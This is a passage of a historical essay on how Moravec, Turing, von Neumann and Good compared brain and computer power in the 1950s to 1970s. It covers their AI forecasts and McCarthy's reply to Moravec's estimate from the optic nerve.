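# Brain and computer power compared: the hardware estimates of the 1970s and the forecasts of artificial intelligence built on them

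## Computers, brains and artificial intelligence in the mid-1970s

In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a graduate student working on robot vision at Stanford University, estimated that the computers in artificial intelligence laboratories were about a million times less powerful than the human brain. He set out the comparison in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), where he also estimated from electronics prices that the gap would close in about ten years. A hardware-based forecast like this one derives a date for machine intelligence from an estimate of the brain's computing power and a trend in the power or price of computers. Others had compared brains with computers before, and many have since, but Moravec's version is unusually easy to check because he wrote out the calculations.

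The claim that the brain is "a million times" more powerful than a computer needs a unit that applies to both, because a brain runs no programs and executes no instructions. Moravec made the comparison in two ways, one based on the optic nerve and the processing of pictures, the other on the rate at which nerve cells switch on and off, and got similar results. In a less technical version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), he put the computer's shortfall at a factor of between a hundred thousand and a million.

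### Neurons

Nerve cells, or neurons, work mainly by signalling to one another. When enough signals from other neurons arrive close together, a neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along its nerve fibre, a long thin extension of the cell. The human optic nerve, which links an eye to the brain, is a bundle of about a million such fibres. A fibre meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction where the first cell makes the second more or less likely to fire. A single neuron can have thousands of synapses.

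For one of his two estimates, Moravec treated a neuron as having two states, "firing" and "not firing", and assumed that it could switch between them about once a millisecond. He listed this among several assumptions that he admitted were open to attack. It is a large simplification because it does not count activity at the synapses separately, which would make the estimate far higher.

He also offered a rough scale of nervous systems. A hundred neurons are enough for most animals that stay in one place, and a thousand for a slug or a worm. A bee, with its fast but stereotyped behaviour, has about a million. Vision that forms images takes a billion, and animals of near-human intelligence have something like a hundred billion. (When Moravec came to the actual calculation he assumed forty billion for humans, less than half of that, which gives some idea of how loose the inputs were.)

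Neurons are slow compared with electronics. For a device in a computer of the period, Moravec used a switching time of 100 nanoseconds (a ten-millionth of a second), ten thousand times faster than his figure for a neuron. But the brain's billions of neurons can all be active at once, while an ordinary computer of the 1970s worked through its program one step at a time.

### Bits, instructions and powers of ten

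A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and also the piece of computer memory that records such a choice as a 0 or a 1. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so 18 bits are enough to distinguish 2^18, or 262,144, different things. Moravec made the simplifying assumption that a neuron holds one bit at any moment, which allowed him to put brains and computers on the same scale.

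An instruction is one elementary step a computer performs, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another place in the program. The usual measure of speed was millions of instructions per second (MIPS). This measure is rough because some instructions take longer than others, and one machine's instruction may do more than another's.

The calculations involve large numbers, which are easier to handle as powers of ten, where 10^6 is a million, 10^9 a billion and 10^12 a trillion. To multiply powers of ten, one adds the exponents, so a million machines each running a million instructions per second together run 10^6 × 10^6 = 10^12 instructions per second. In this subject, an estimate within an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the truth is good, and the difference between forty billion and a hundred billion neurons hardly matters.

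### The KA-10

The computer in Moravec's comparison was the KA-10, the early model of the PDP-10, a large machine from Digital Equipment Corporation. *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1978) tells its history from the maker's side. The company shipped the first KA-10 in September 1967. Its instructions were nearly the same as those of the older PDP-6. The designers of the PDP-6 had taken advice from John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, the founders of the artificial intelligence project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The designers wanted a machine that many people could use at once and that would run Lisp, McCarthy's programming language for handling symbols and lists, well. This helps explain why artificial intelligence laboratories bought the KA-10.

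Its memory held up to 2^18 (262,144) words, the 36-bit units in which the machine handled data. That is about 9.4 million bits, or a little over one megabyte, which was generous for the time. Earnest (1995) recalls in *SAIL Away* that when the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory installed a PDP-6 in 1966, a quarter of that amount filled eight large cabinets.

Moravec put the KA-10's speed at one instruction per microsecond, or 1 MIPS. Bell and colleagues, the machine's makers, list an average of 0.38 MIPS, and *1960 – Stanford Cart*, a history of the laboratory's robot vehicle on the website Cyberneticzoo, gives about 0.65. One memory cycle took a microsecond and an addition took about twice as long, so 1 MIPS seems closer to a maximum than an average. In estimates that depend on the instruction rate, the makers' figure would widen the millionfold gap between machine and brain by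 only a factor of two or three. It would not affect the optic-nerve estimate, which starts from the time a picture-processing routine took to run.

By the late 1970s the KA-10 was no longer a big computer. A KA-10 system had cost about half a million dollars when new, according to Moravec, while the largest scientific computers then on sale cost around ten million and ran about 100 times as fast. By his estimate, even a laboratory that spent twenty times as much would have had a machine ten thousand times less powerful than a brain.

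Researchers also had to share the KA-10. Stanford News Service's *'Retirement party' for 25-year-old computer*, about the Stanford machine, defines time-sharing as the simultaneous use of one large computer by many people at remote terminals. From 1971 everyone at the Stanford laboratory had a terminal on the desk, and Earnest describes people using the system to edit text, check spelling and play Spacewar as well as to do research. Moravec reckoned that sharing left each user about a tenth of the machine's power. Writing in a convenient high-level language instead of machine code reduced that by another factor of ten. Running the program under an interpreter, which translates each step as it goes, could reduce it by a further factor of ten. Someone working in interpreted Lisp might therefore have a thousandth of the KA-10's power. Moravec's millionfold gap is for the whole machine running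 the most efficient possible code, so the gap he and his colleagues faced in daily work was wider.

### What programs could do by 1977

Artificial intelligence was about twenty years old as an organised field, and in the preceding ten years alone it had absorbed thousands of person-years of work. Moravec gave a short inventory of the results. The successes were mostly in tasks that educated people find hard:

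- In checkers, Arthur Samuel's program could occasionally beat champions.
- In chess, programs regularly played at a good amateur level. A program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in March 1977, by Moravec's dating, against players in the grades just below master. It ran on a Control Data Cyber 176, about 20 times as fast as the computers that earlier chess programs had used.
- In mathematics, a ten-year effort at MIT had produced Mathlab, which did symbolic algebra, trigonometry and calculus better in many ways than most people with experience in them.

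Programs had done less well at language and perception. Some could understand typed English if the sentences kept to a restricted grammar and vocabulary. Others could interpret spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words. Moravec's example of success in vision was a program that could decide whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft. He found computer performance most disappointing in seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, which humans do without apparent effort.

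In his own research, for example, he was trying to get a vehicle with a television camera to find its way through a cluttered space and avoid the obstacles. The program tracked objects from one image to the next and estimated their distance from how far they shifted as the vehicle moved. Although he had written it to compute only what was necessary, it took several minutes for each image. He often had to process tens of images to see whether a change had helped, which took hours. Some of the ideas he most wanted to try, such as taking pictures at intervals much shorter than two feet of travel, needed very little new programming but would have slowed the work by another factor of 10 or 100, so that a test took days or weeks.

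Robot navigation was still slow at the end of the decade. In his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980), Moravec reported that the vehicle needed 10 to 15 minutes of computing for each move and covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. He used a KL-10, a later PDP-10 that was nearly five times as fast as the KA-10 according to the makers' figures.

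Someone in this position could understandably blame the computer, but the inventory is Moravec's own and suits his case. He held that machines did worst in the functions for which human beings have special wiring. A shortage of computing power would explain that pattern, but so would researchers not knowing what a vision program should do, since nobody had yet written one that saw well at any speed. McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas.

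### The three parts of a hardware-based forecast

To get a date from the claim that computers are "a million times too weak", a forecaster needs an estimate of the computing power a brain requires, a trend from which to project when that much power will be affordable, and some reason to think that intelligence will follow once the hardware exists.

Moravec distinguished hardware from intelligence, at least when he was being careful. By "human equivalence" he meant hardware with as much computing power as a human nervous system, which a machine could have even if nobody knew what program to run on it. In the last part of the 1978 text, he asked the reader to suppose that such hardware would be available in ten years for about the price of a medium-large computer, and that software would keep pace. His forecast that machines that think as well as people would appear in ten years depended on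 both suppositions. The only reason he gave for the second, in a parenthesis, was that big computers are a great help in writing programs.

The hardware date is simple arithmetic. If the gap is a factor G, and the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys grows by a factor r each year, the gap closes after

T = log G / log r years.

Take the long-run rate that Moravec read off his price data, a factor of ten every five years. Each order of magnitude in the gap then costs five years. (A gap of a million would take thirty years at that rate. Moravec got to ten by expecting a faster fall in prices and by allowing a budget that could already buy a thousand small machines in 1976.)

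A bad estimate of the brain's power therefore affects the forecast less than one might expect. If neurons do a hundred times more than Moravec's switches, the forecast date moves back ten years at the long-run rate of growth in computer power. That is a serious error, but the date is still within a working lifetime. The estimate can also be too high, because the brain may use its power inefficiently, in which case a well-designed program would need less.

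Even if the price trend continues, it may not help artificial intelligence much, because a laboratory gains nothing from a falling price per transistor until somebody buys it a more powerful computer. Bell and colleagues report, for example, that the manufacturer of the PDP-10 series held the price of the line roughly constant and put the improvement into speed. Their averages rise from 0.25 MIPS for the PDP-6 of 1964 to 1.8 MIPS for the KL-10 of 1975, a factor of seven in eleven years. Moravec's own trend implies that the computing power a dollar bought grew by a factor of more than a hundred over the same period. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he remembered the computers available to the field as having stayed at 1 MIPS for twenty years. The manufacturer's figures do not quite support that, but he was right that the laboratories benefited little from the fall in prices.

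The step from hardware to intelligence can't be calculated in the same way, because there is no rate to put into the formula. If the missing programs depend on discoveries that nobody has made, a forecaster can estimate the brain's power and computer prices correctly and still be wrong about the date of artificial intelligence by any number of years. Intelligence could also arrive earlier than forecast, since a sufficiently clever program might work before the hardware matches a brain. Because errors can cancel, a roughly correct date does not show that the brain estimate, the price trend and the assumption about software were each sound.

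## Neuron counts and dates before Moravec: Turing, von Neumann and Good

When Moravec assumed forty billion neurons for his calculation, writers on computers had been quoting neuron counts for nearly thirty years, usually ten billion. In an article of the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch treated the brain as a computing machine made of ten billion relays, or switches with two states each. Vacuum tubes, the switching devices in the computers of the day, worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but McCulloch thought that ten billion of them would not fit in a large building and would need the power of Niagara Falls. He reckoned that ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, had no more relays than a flatworm.

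Alan Turing gave a date and an estimate of the brain's memory, but did not derive either from the other. John von Neumann compared neurons and electronic components in detail but gave no date. I. J. Good included a neuron count, a cost and a year in the same argument, although the year depended very little on the count.

### Turing: storage and fifty years

Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory of computing before electronic computers existed, compared the brain and the computer by their memory instead of their switches. According to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, an online history, he said in an early lecture that the brain could hold about 10 billion bits. The ACE, the machine he was then designing, would hold about 200,000 bits.

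In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing reported that estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits and leaned towards the low end. He thought that only a small fraction of this storage served the higher kinds of thinking. His test for a machine was the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He said he would be surprised if playing it well took more than 10^9 bits. He believed that in about fifty years computers with that much storage would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

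Turing did not derive his fifty-year forecast from his storage estimate. He considered 10^7 bits, a hundredth of that estimate, practicable with the techniques of 1950 (a fully equipped KA-10 had about that much main memory seventeen years later). At Moravec's long-run rate, a hundredfold increase would take ten years. Turing also saw no need for faster machines, because their components already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

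Turing thought the remaining problem was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that about sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. His arithmetic is right, since sixty people writing 365,000 digits a year each would produce about 1.1 × 10^9 digits in that time. But he chose the fifty years before doing the calculation, and twice as many people could have finished in twenty-five. He assumed that engineers would provide enough storage and guessed how long it would take to learn how to use it, so his forecast wasn't based on hardware.

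### Von Neumann: number, speed, size and energy

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design some of the first electronic computers, made the most careful comparison of the period. He wrote it as a set of lectures for Yale University while he was dying of cancer, and he left the manuscript unfinished. It came out in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*.

Von Neumann counted "active organs", the parts that respond to signals by sending signals of their own. In a brain these are neurons and in a computer they are tubes or transistors. His figures were roughly these:

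| | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in one system | 10^10 | 3,000 to 30,000 | Brain, by 10^5 to 10^6 or so |
| Time before it can act again | 10^-2 second | 10^-6 to 10^-7 second | Machine, by 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Volume per component | 10^-7 cubic centimetre | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres | Brain, by 10^8 to 10^9 |
| Power per component | 10^-9 watt | 0.1 watt (transistor), 5 to 10 watts (tube) | Brain, by 10^8 to 10^9 |

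Estimates of a neuron's speed depend on which interval is measured. A signal crosses a synapse in about 0.1 milliseconds, but the cell then needs around 15 milliseconds before it can respond normally again. Von Neumann thought the longer time was the one that mattered. Moravec's figure of 1 millisecond lies between the two.

Von Neumann then divided the brain's advantage in size by the machine's advantage in speed and found that, for the same volume or power, neurons could perform about 10^4 times as many actions per second as the electronics of the 1950s. This figure measures the quality of the components, not how far a particular computer fell short of a particular brain.

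Multiplying the number of components by their speed puts a large computer of the mid-1950s implausibly close to the brain. Ten billion neurons, each acting a hundred times a second, make 10^12 actions per second. A computer with 3,000 electronic components, each acting a million times a second, makes 3 × 10^9, and one with 30,000 of the fastest components makes 3 × 10^11, so the brain is ahead by a factor of only 3 to 300. In a computer that does one thing at a time, most components do nothing useful at any given moment, so their combined switching speed is a poor measure of how much work gets done.

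Von Neumann also had reservations about counting each neuron as one organ. Some neurons respond only when signals arrive at particular combinations of synapses, and he thought such a cell should count as more than one. He suggested that counting synapses instead would raise the brain's total by a factor of 10 to 100.

Von Neumann's memory estimate was much larger than Turing's. He supposed that each of the brain's 10^10 neurons takes in 14 bits a second and that the brain never truly erases anything. Over sixty years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds, this comes to 2.8 × 10^20 bits. Computers of the time held 10^5 to 10^6 bits. McCulloch had arrived at 10^13 by treating memory as a file of snapshots, taken up to ten times a second and holding at most about a thousand bits each. Turing's preferred value was near 10^10. The highest and lowest of these estimates for the brain differ by a factor of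 about 10^10, while hardly anyone's neuron count was off by more than a factor of ten. At Moravec's rate, using von Neumann's figure instead of Turing's would move a forecast by fifty years.

Von Neumann made no such forecast. The only prediction he attached to these figures was that he expected components to reach switching times of 10^-8 to 10^-9 second within another decade.

### Good's dates and costs, 1958 to 1970

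I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist who had worked with Turing during the war, was much readier to name a year. He first did so in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a central date of 1978 and a range from 1972 to 1988. The guess assumed that such a brain would be built within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not.

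In the lecture, Good treated the neuron count as an argument against the forecast. He gave about five billion neurons for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and ten billion for the whole brain. He noted that the figure for the cortex dated from 1899 and had hardly changed since. So many neurons suggested that the work would take a long time, and a chimpanzee has almost as many but would be little use in scientific work. Good countered with the progress of electronics. In ten years, electronic units might be a million times as fast as neurons, as well as more reliable, very small and cheap. Designers could also choose intelligently, whereas evolution had worked blindly. These were reasons for optimism, but Good did not calculate the twenty-year forecast from them.

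Good returned to the question in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he treated brain size almost as a scale of intelligence. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, one could then build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. Its makers would educate it, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine, and science would then advance explosively. Good guessed that "all this" would happen in 1978.

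He also gave a cost, which Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, transcribes as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars. That is about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Good explained that he had put it so high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. His total comes to five cents per neuron, or a twentieth of a cent per dendrite. He did not say what he expected a part to cost, so nobody can redo the calculation. He added that he might have overestimated, because future electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons.

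The year in Good's 1962 estimate matches his earlier guess, since twenty years from December 1958 is the end of 1978. He seems to have kept that guess and added a new price based on neurons.

Good introduced the name "ultraintelligent machine", for one that far surpasses anybody in every intellectual activity, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He now estimated the cost at ten dollars per artificial neuron, two hundred times what the 1962 figures imply, or a hundred billion dollars to simulate all of a person's neurons. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", a thousandth of what one writer had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes to be worth to the world. A millikeynes was £100 million, and the simulation would cost several hundred times that. Good hoped that what people and computers achieved together by about 1980 would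 persuade donors to give more. The large grants would therefore arrive after the date he had given in 1962 for the finished machine.

Good was less specific about timing in his 1965 paper. Muehlhauser quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) predicts such a machine "within a few decades", but Muehlhauser quotes a more specific date from the body of the paper, "c. 1994 ± 10". Other readers have reported 1993, a small difference given the margin of ten years either way.

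In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's central date moved sixteen years later. His first and last ranges overlap only from 1984 to 1988. Over the same period, his figure for the cortex rose from five billion neurons to ten billion and returned to five billion in the 1965 paper, but his dates do not appear to have changed with it.

### Trading speed for number

Good's remark about having overestimated the cost contains the idea that makes component counts useful to a forecaster. A component a million times faster than a neuron can perhaps do the work of a million neurons, one after another, so a machine might not need ten billion electronic components, a number nobody in 1962 could hope to assemble.

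McCulloch had stated the general principle that a pattern of pulses across many relays at one moment can become a pattern of pulses on one relay over as many successive moments, and vice versa. If each neuron either fires or doesn't once a millisecond, an electronic unit that can determine whether a neuron fires in a nanosecond can handle a million neurons in turn every millisecond. Ten billion neurons would then need ten thousand units, a number that von Neumann's large computers already contained.

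Taken at face value, this would make the machine implausibly cheap. If the cost falls in proportion to the number of parts, Good's $500 million machine would cost $500. He claimed only that his estimate might be too high.

A neuron's "decision" takes a serial unit more than one step, because a neuron with a hundred dendrites has at least a hundred inputs and the unit has to look at each of them. If each input takes one nanosecond step, the unit gets through ten thousand neurons in a millisecond instead of a million, and the brain needs a million units. Multiple inputs on the same dendrite raise that number further. By 1965 Good wrote of thousands of synapses per neuron, and he mentioned that a speaker at a recent meeting had put the number at 300,000. With his five billion neurons and a thousand synapses each, the machine needs five million units. With 300,000 synapses each it needs one and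 a half billion, so a unit a million times faster than a neuron replaces only about three neurons.

Good drew the same conclusion from his figures. He thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent machine, even with a millionfold advantage in speed, would have to be "ultraparallel", with huge numbers of elements working at once. In 1962 he had suggested that speed might make the machine cheaper, but three years later he no longer expected speed to make up for having fewer parts.

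He reasonably allowed that a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second, because neurons are unreliable and the brain presumably does much of its work several times over. By McCulloch's figures, nerve cells fire about 20 times a second on average, between a tenth and a hundredth of their maximum rate, so a program that attended only to the neurons that were firing could skip most of the work. Such savings might reduce the number of operations needed by a factor of ten or a hundred, possibly more, but nobody in the 1960s could have said how much.

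### Memory and wiring

A fast component that stands in for a million neurons must store the state of each one. Von Neumann had seen this difficulty before Good wrote. He pointed out that some operations need the results of others, so parallel and serial operation are not freely interchangeable. A machine that does in turn what a brain does at once almost always needs extra memory to hold the early results while it works on the later ones.

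Simulating the brain Good described in 1962 would take 10^10 bits just to record whether each neuron is firing, about a thousand times the full memory of a KA-10. Recording the connections takes much more. In a brain, nerve fibres physically connect the neurons, but a serial machine needs a list of which neuron is connected to which. Picking out one neuron among ten billion takes about 33 bits, so listing a hundred inputs for each neuron takes some 3 × 10^13 bits, before recording how strong any connection is. That would fill the memory of more than three million KA-10s, and faster components would not reduce the amount needed.

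The machine also has to read the list from memory, which was slow. Von Neumann gave 5 to 15 microseconds for fetching a number from the magnetic-core memories of his time, and the KA-10 took one microsecond. A component that could switch a billion times a second would be idle nearly all the time if memory could supply only a million numbers a second, and this would reduce Good's millionfold advantage by a factor of a thousand.

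In 1961 Marvin Minsky, as quoted by Muehlhauser, doubted that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence over fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. But he thought it was possible.

Good worried less about storing information than about retrieving it. He argued in 1965 that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine could already hold that many. At a hundred bits per statement, that is 10^9 bits, the amount Turing had allowed for the imitation game. Good found human recall almost magical, and he expected a machine to need parallel working for that too. To connect artificial neurons, he suggested giving each one a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two neighbours tuned to the same frequency would then be connected without a wire, and better tuning would make the connection stronger.

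None of this specifies which neurons to connect. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out in 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser also quotes, that nobody would know how to connect ten billion circuit elements to make a brain. Good had already proposed, in the 1958 lecture, leaving much of the wiring to chance. In his view, a large enough random network would contain every circuit it needed, and training would strengthen the useful ones. He cheerfully admitted that this solved some design problems by evading them.

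Random wiring might save memory at first, since a computer can regenerate an apparently random list from a short formula instead of storing it. But once the network learns, each connection that training has strengthened or weakened needs its own entry in memory, and by Good's count there are about 10^12 of them.

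## The estimate from the optic nerve

A neuron count does not show how much work each neuron does, so Good's costs and von Neumann's ratios were hard to convert into a figure for computing power. In one of his two estimates, Moravec avoided this difficulty by starting from a task that brains and computers both perform, picking out features such as edges in pictures. The number of seconds a KA-10 needs to do what the human visual system does in one second shows how many times faster the visual system is.

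Moravec's unit of work was the simple operator, one elementary step of processing applied to a whole picture. A computer holds a picture as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point, or pixel. His example was a high-pass filter, which subtracts from each pixel the average brightness of its surroundings. This removes gradual shading and leaves edges and fine detail. Other simple operators detect edges, curves, the angle of a line, or movement. The result at each pixel depends only on that pixel and its near neighbours. Physiologists had found nerve cells involved in the early stages of vision in a few animals that respond to the same kinds of feature.

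### The calculation

For the human side of the comparison, Moravec used three numbers:

- The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he took the eye to deliver a picture of a million pixels.
- The visual cortex, the part of the cortex that handles signals from the eyes, is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operator. He therefore assumed a thousand operators for each picture.
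- The eye can handle ten pictures a second.

The human visual system therefore applies 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 simple operators a second, each to a picture of a million pixels.

On a KA-10, a carefully hand-coded routine took at least 10 seconds to apply one operator to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. That is 65,536 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million, so a million-pixel picture would take 160 seconds. The computer manages 1/160 of an operator per second, and the gap is

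10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000.

Moravec then reduced this figure because a visual system might not need every operator at every point of every picture. A general-purpose computer can skip the unnecessary ones, whereas nerve cells are fixed in place. His reduction of "an order of magnitude" would leave 160,000, but he gave the figure as 100,000.

The result covers vision only. Moravec's chart in the 1978 version of the essay placed human vision about a factor of ten below the whole human nervous system. Multiplying the reduced figure by ten brings it back to about a million, close to his other estimate, though he did not spell out this step.

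The estimate is the product of its inputs, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the estimate tenfold.

### Pixels, depth and pictures per second

The figure of a million fibres is the most reliable input, and anatomists still give about that number. Each fibre is connected to several of the retina's light-sensitive cells, the rods and cones, as Moravec noted, so the retina processes the picture before it reaches the nerve. (He counted 10 million of these cells in an eye, while the modern figure is over 100 million.) Fibres of different types also carry different information about the same patch of the scene, so a million fibres correspond to fewer than a million pixels. On the other hand, Moravec counted only one of a person's two eyes. These corrections partly cancel, and none is likely to matter much in an estimate this rough.

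The figure of a thousand operators is much shakier. The human visual cortex is about two millimetres thick. A thousandth of that is two micrometres, less than the width of a single nerve cell's body, so a layer of neurons that thin cannot exist. Thickness was also the wrong thing to measure, as physiologists could have told Moravec at the time. He cited a 1963 article by David Hubel, who had been recording with Torsten Wiesel from cells in the visual cortex of cats. They had found that cells lying one below another tend to respond to lines at the same angle and that the cells for other angles lie off to the side, so the cortex is not a stack of a thousand different operators with the picture passing through them from top to bottom.

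The number itself may still be reasonable. Moravec allowed a billion neurons for vision, or a thousand for each fibre of the optic nerve. If one neuron does the work of one operator at one pixel, a thousand operators is about right. If an operation takes several neurons working together, as it does in the retina, the number falls to a few hundred. This is a better argument than the one from thickness, but it depends on what a neuron does, a question the vision estimate was supposed to avoid.

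Moravec also had to assume that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina, with successive layers producing more and more abstract descriptions of the scene. Hubel and Wiesel's results supported him for the first stage in the cortex, since a cell that responds to a line at one angle is doing something very like a simple operator. Nobody in 1976 could say what the later stages compute. Physiologists now know that cortical areas also send a great many signals back to earlier ones, so the picture does not just move forward from one operator to the next. The well-understood part of the system was a small fraction of the whole, and Moravec assumed that the rest was more of the same. (He later based his estimate on the retina alone.)

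The figure of ten pictures a second is also debatable, because people notice flicker at several times that rate. Moravec attributed this to special operators for flicker and assumed that the rest of the visual system works more slowly. If he was wrong and the whole system handles fifty pictures a second, the gap is five times wider, which would add about three and a half years to a forecast at the long-run rate.

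### Ten seconds for one operator

The computer's side of the estimate depends on how efficiently the routine was written, though it looks more solid because anyone with a KA-10 could time it. Ten seconds for 65,536 pixels is about 150 microseconds per pixel, or 150 instructions at the speed Moravec gave for the machine, which is a lot for subtracting a local average. A program that adds up a seven-by-seven neighbourhood afresh for every pixel, at three instructions per number, would need about that many. A program that keeps a running total, adding the pixels that enter the neighbourhood and subtracting those that leave it, needs only a few additions per pixel, however large the neighbourhood is. Moravec did not say how large his neighbourhood was or how the routine worked.

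Moravec's own later program was quicker. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes an "interest operator" that chose distinctive points for the robot to track. For small square windows all over the picture, it added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in each of four directions and kept the smallest of the four sums as the window's score. It then looked for windows that scored higher than all those around them. This is more complicated than subtracting an average, yet it took only 75 milliseconds on a KL-10 for a picture reduced to 120 by 128 pixels. That is about 5 microseconds per pixel, or perhaps 25 on a KA-10, which was about a fifth as fast. The routine in the 1976 estimate took six times as long. If 25 microseconds is typical of a well-written simple operator, the gap before any reduction is about 250,000 instead of 1.6 million.

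Memory was also a problem, as Moravec mentioned in passing. With 64 shades of grey, a million-pixel picture takes up six million bits. A KA-10 with full memory held 9.4 million bits, so it had room for the original picture but not also for the filtered copy.

### Machine code, Lisp or new wiring

The choice of programming method affects the estimate far more than any of these corrections. Moravec assumed machine code. He reckoned that the same work in interpreted Lisp would need 10 to 100 times as many machines, or between one and ten million KA-10s after his reduction. Far fewer would be enough if someone took the computers apart and rewired the components for the task, and in 1978 he added "perhaps only one!"

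This remark is more plausible than it sounds. Moravec credited the KA-10 with 100,000 switching devices, each able to change state ten million times a second, for a total of 10^12 changes a second. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10^10 single-pixel operations a second. The devices in one KA-10 could therefore supply a hundred changes for each operation, or over a thousand after his reduction. Adding two six-bit numbers takes a few dozen changes, so a hundred is tight and a thousand is fairly comfortable. But this assumes that nearly every device is busy nearly all the time and that the pixels arrive when needed, both of which would be hard to arrange.

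A person's visual system could thus have anywhere from about one to ten million times the computing power of a KA-10, depending on how people used the machine. Moravec explained the spread as a trade-off between the designer's time and the machine's. A Lisp program is easy to write but slow to run, while special wiring is very fast but has to be designed and does only one thing.

The appropriate figure depends on the purpose. The brain's visual system is specially wired, so a fair comparison of hardware sets it against specially wired electronics. The gap then nearly disappears, and the main thing missing is the wiring diagram. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to build and expects to change the program every day can't rewire the machine each time, so Moravec's figure of a hundred thousand to a million fairly describes that researcher's position. The figure reflects both the limits of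 1970s electronics and the extra computing power needed to keep the machine easy to reprogram.

### McCarthy's 44 hours

McCarthy answered within three weeks. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), in a computer file dated 29 May, raised general doubts about whether the field's problem was a lack of speed. He also accepted Moravec's vision estimate and used it to argue against him.

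If the visual system applies a thousand operators to each picture, and a KA-10 needs 160 seconds for each operator, then the KA-10 can apply all of them to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions, which do all the computation without looking for a cleverer way, were known for most AI problems and were impractical only because machines were slow. McCarthy called this "simply false". If such a solution to vision existed, someone could run it overnight and show the result.

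This objection is strong because a slow computer can carry out the same steps as a fast one. A computer a million times slower would take only a day or two to do what the faster one does in a tenth of a second. Moravec's own reduction strengthens the objection further, since it brings the time on a KL-10 down to about half an hour.

It also applies to Moravec's robot, whose camera gave pictures of about 256 by 256 pixels, the size he had used for his timing. A thousand operators on such a picture would take 10,000 seconds on a KA-10 and 2,000 on a KL-10. Moravec's division by 16 reduces the KL-10 time to about two minutes. The finished program spent 10 to 15 minutes at each stop on nine pictures, or between one and two minutes a picture. By the reduced figures, it was therefore using roughly half the computation that a human visual system would use on a picture that small. The result was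 a map of about 100 distinctive points, according to *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, a short retrospective account of the project. In the test runs the program missed white cardboard obstacles about half the time. Either human vision needs far more computation than the reduced estimate allows, or the program was doing the wrong computations because nobody knew which ones were needed.

A slow demonstration can show only so much. The thousand operators would have to store their intermediate results somewhere, and the KA-10's memory could barely hold the first picture. Vision also involves movement, and processing one second of human vision, at ten pictures per second, would take more than 18 days on a KA-10 or nearly four days on a KL-10. A robot's surroundings also change while it computes. During the rover's outdoor run, Moravec reported, shadows moved by up to half a metre between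 one stop and the next, and since the program favoured high-contrast points, it kept trying to track the shadows' edges. Researchers could still test a method on a few stored photographs, which is all that McCarthy's argument requires.

McCarthy also wanted to allow more than "a factor of 16" for not applying every operator everywhere. He gave no figure, but Moravec's next programs suggest that he was right. The abstract of Moravec (1977), *Towards Automatic Visual Obstacle Avoidance*, already lists routines that work on shrunken copies of the picture. The thesis explains how these saved time in finding a small patch of one picture in another. The program first looked for the patch and its wide surroundings in a very coarse version of the picture, then searched only the best-matching area in successively finer versions, down to full detail. Sliding an 8 by 8 patch over every position in a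 256 by 256 picture takes about 3.9 million pixel comparisons. The coarse-to-fine search takes about 26,000, 150 times fewer. It was also more reliable, because the surroundings kept the program from matching a patch to something similar in an unrelated part of the scene.

The 150 applies to one kind of search, and Moravec noted that the saving is smaller when the area to be searched is smaller, so it can't simply replace the 16 in the estimate. Ignoring most of the picture also had a drawback. The interest operator needed contrast to find anything worth tracking, and the smooth white cardboard had almost none at close range. Deciding what a program can safely skip is again a matter of method.

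### Minutes a picture, hours a test

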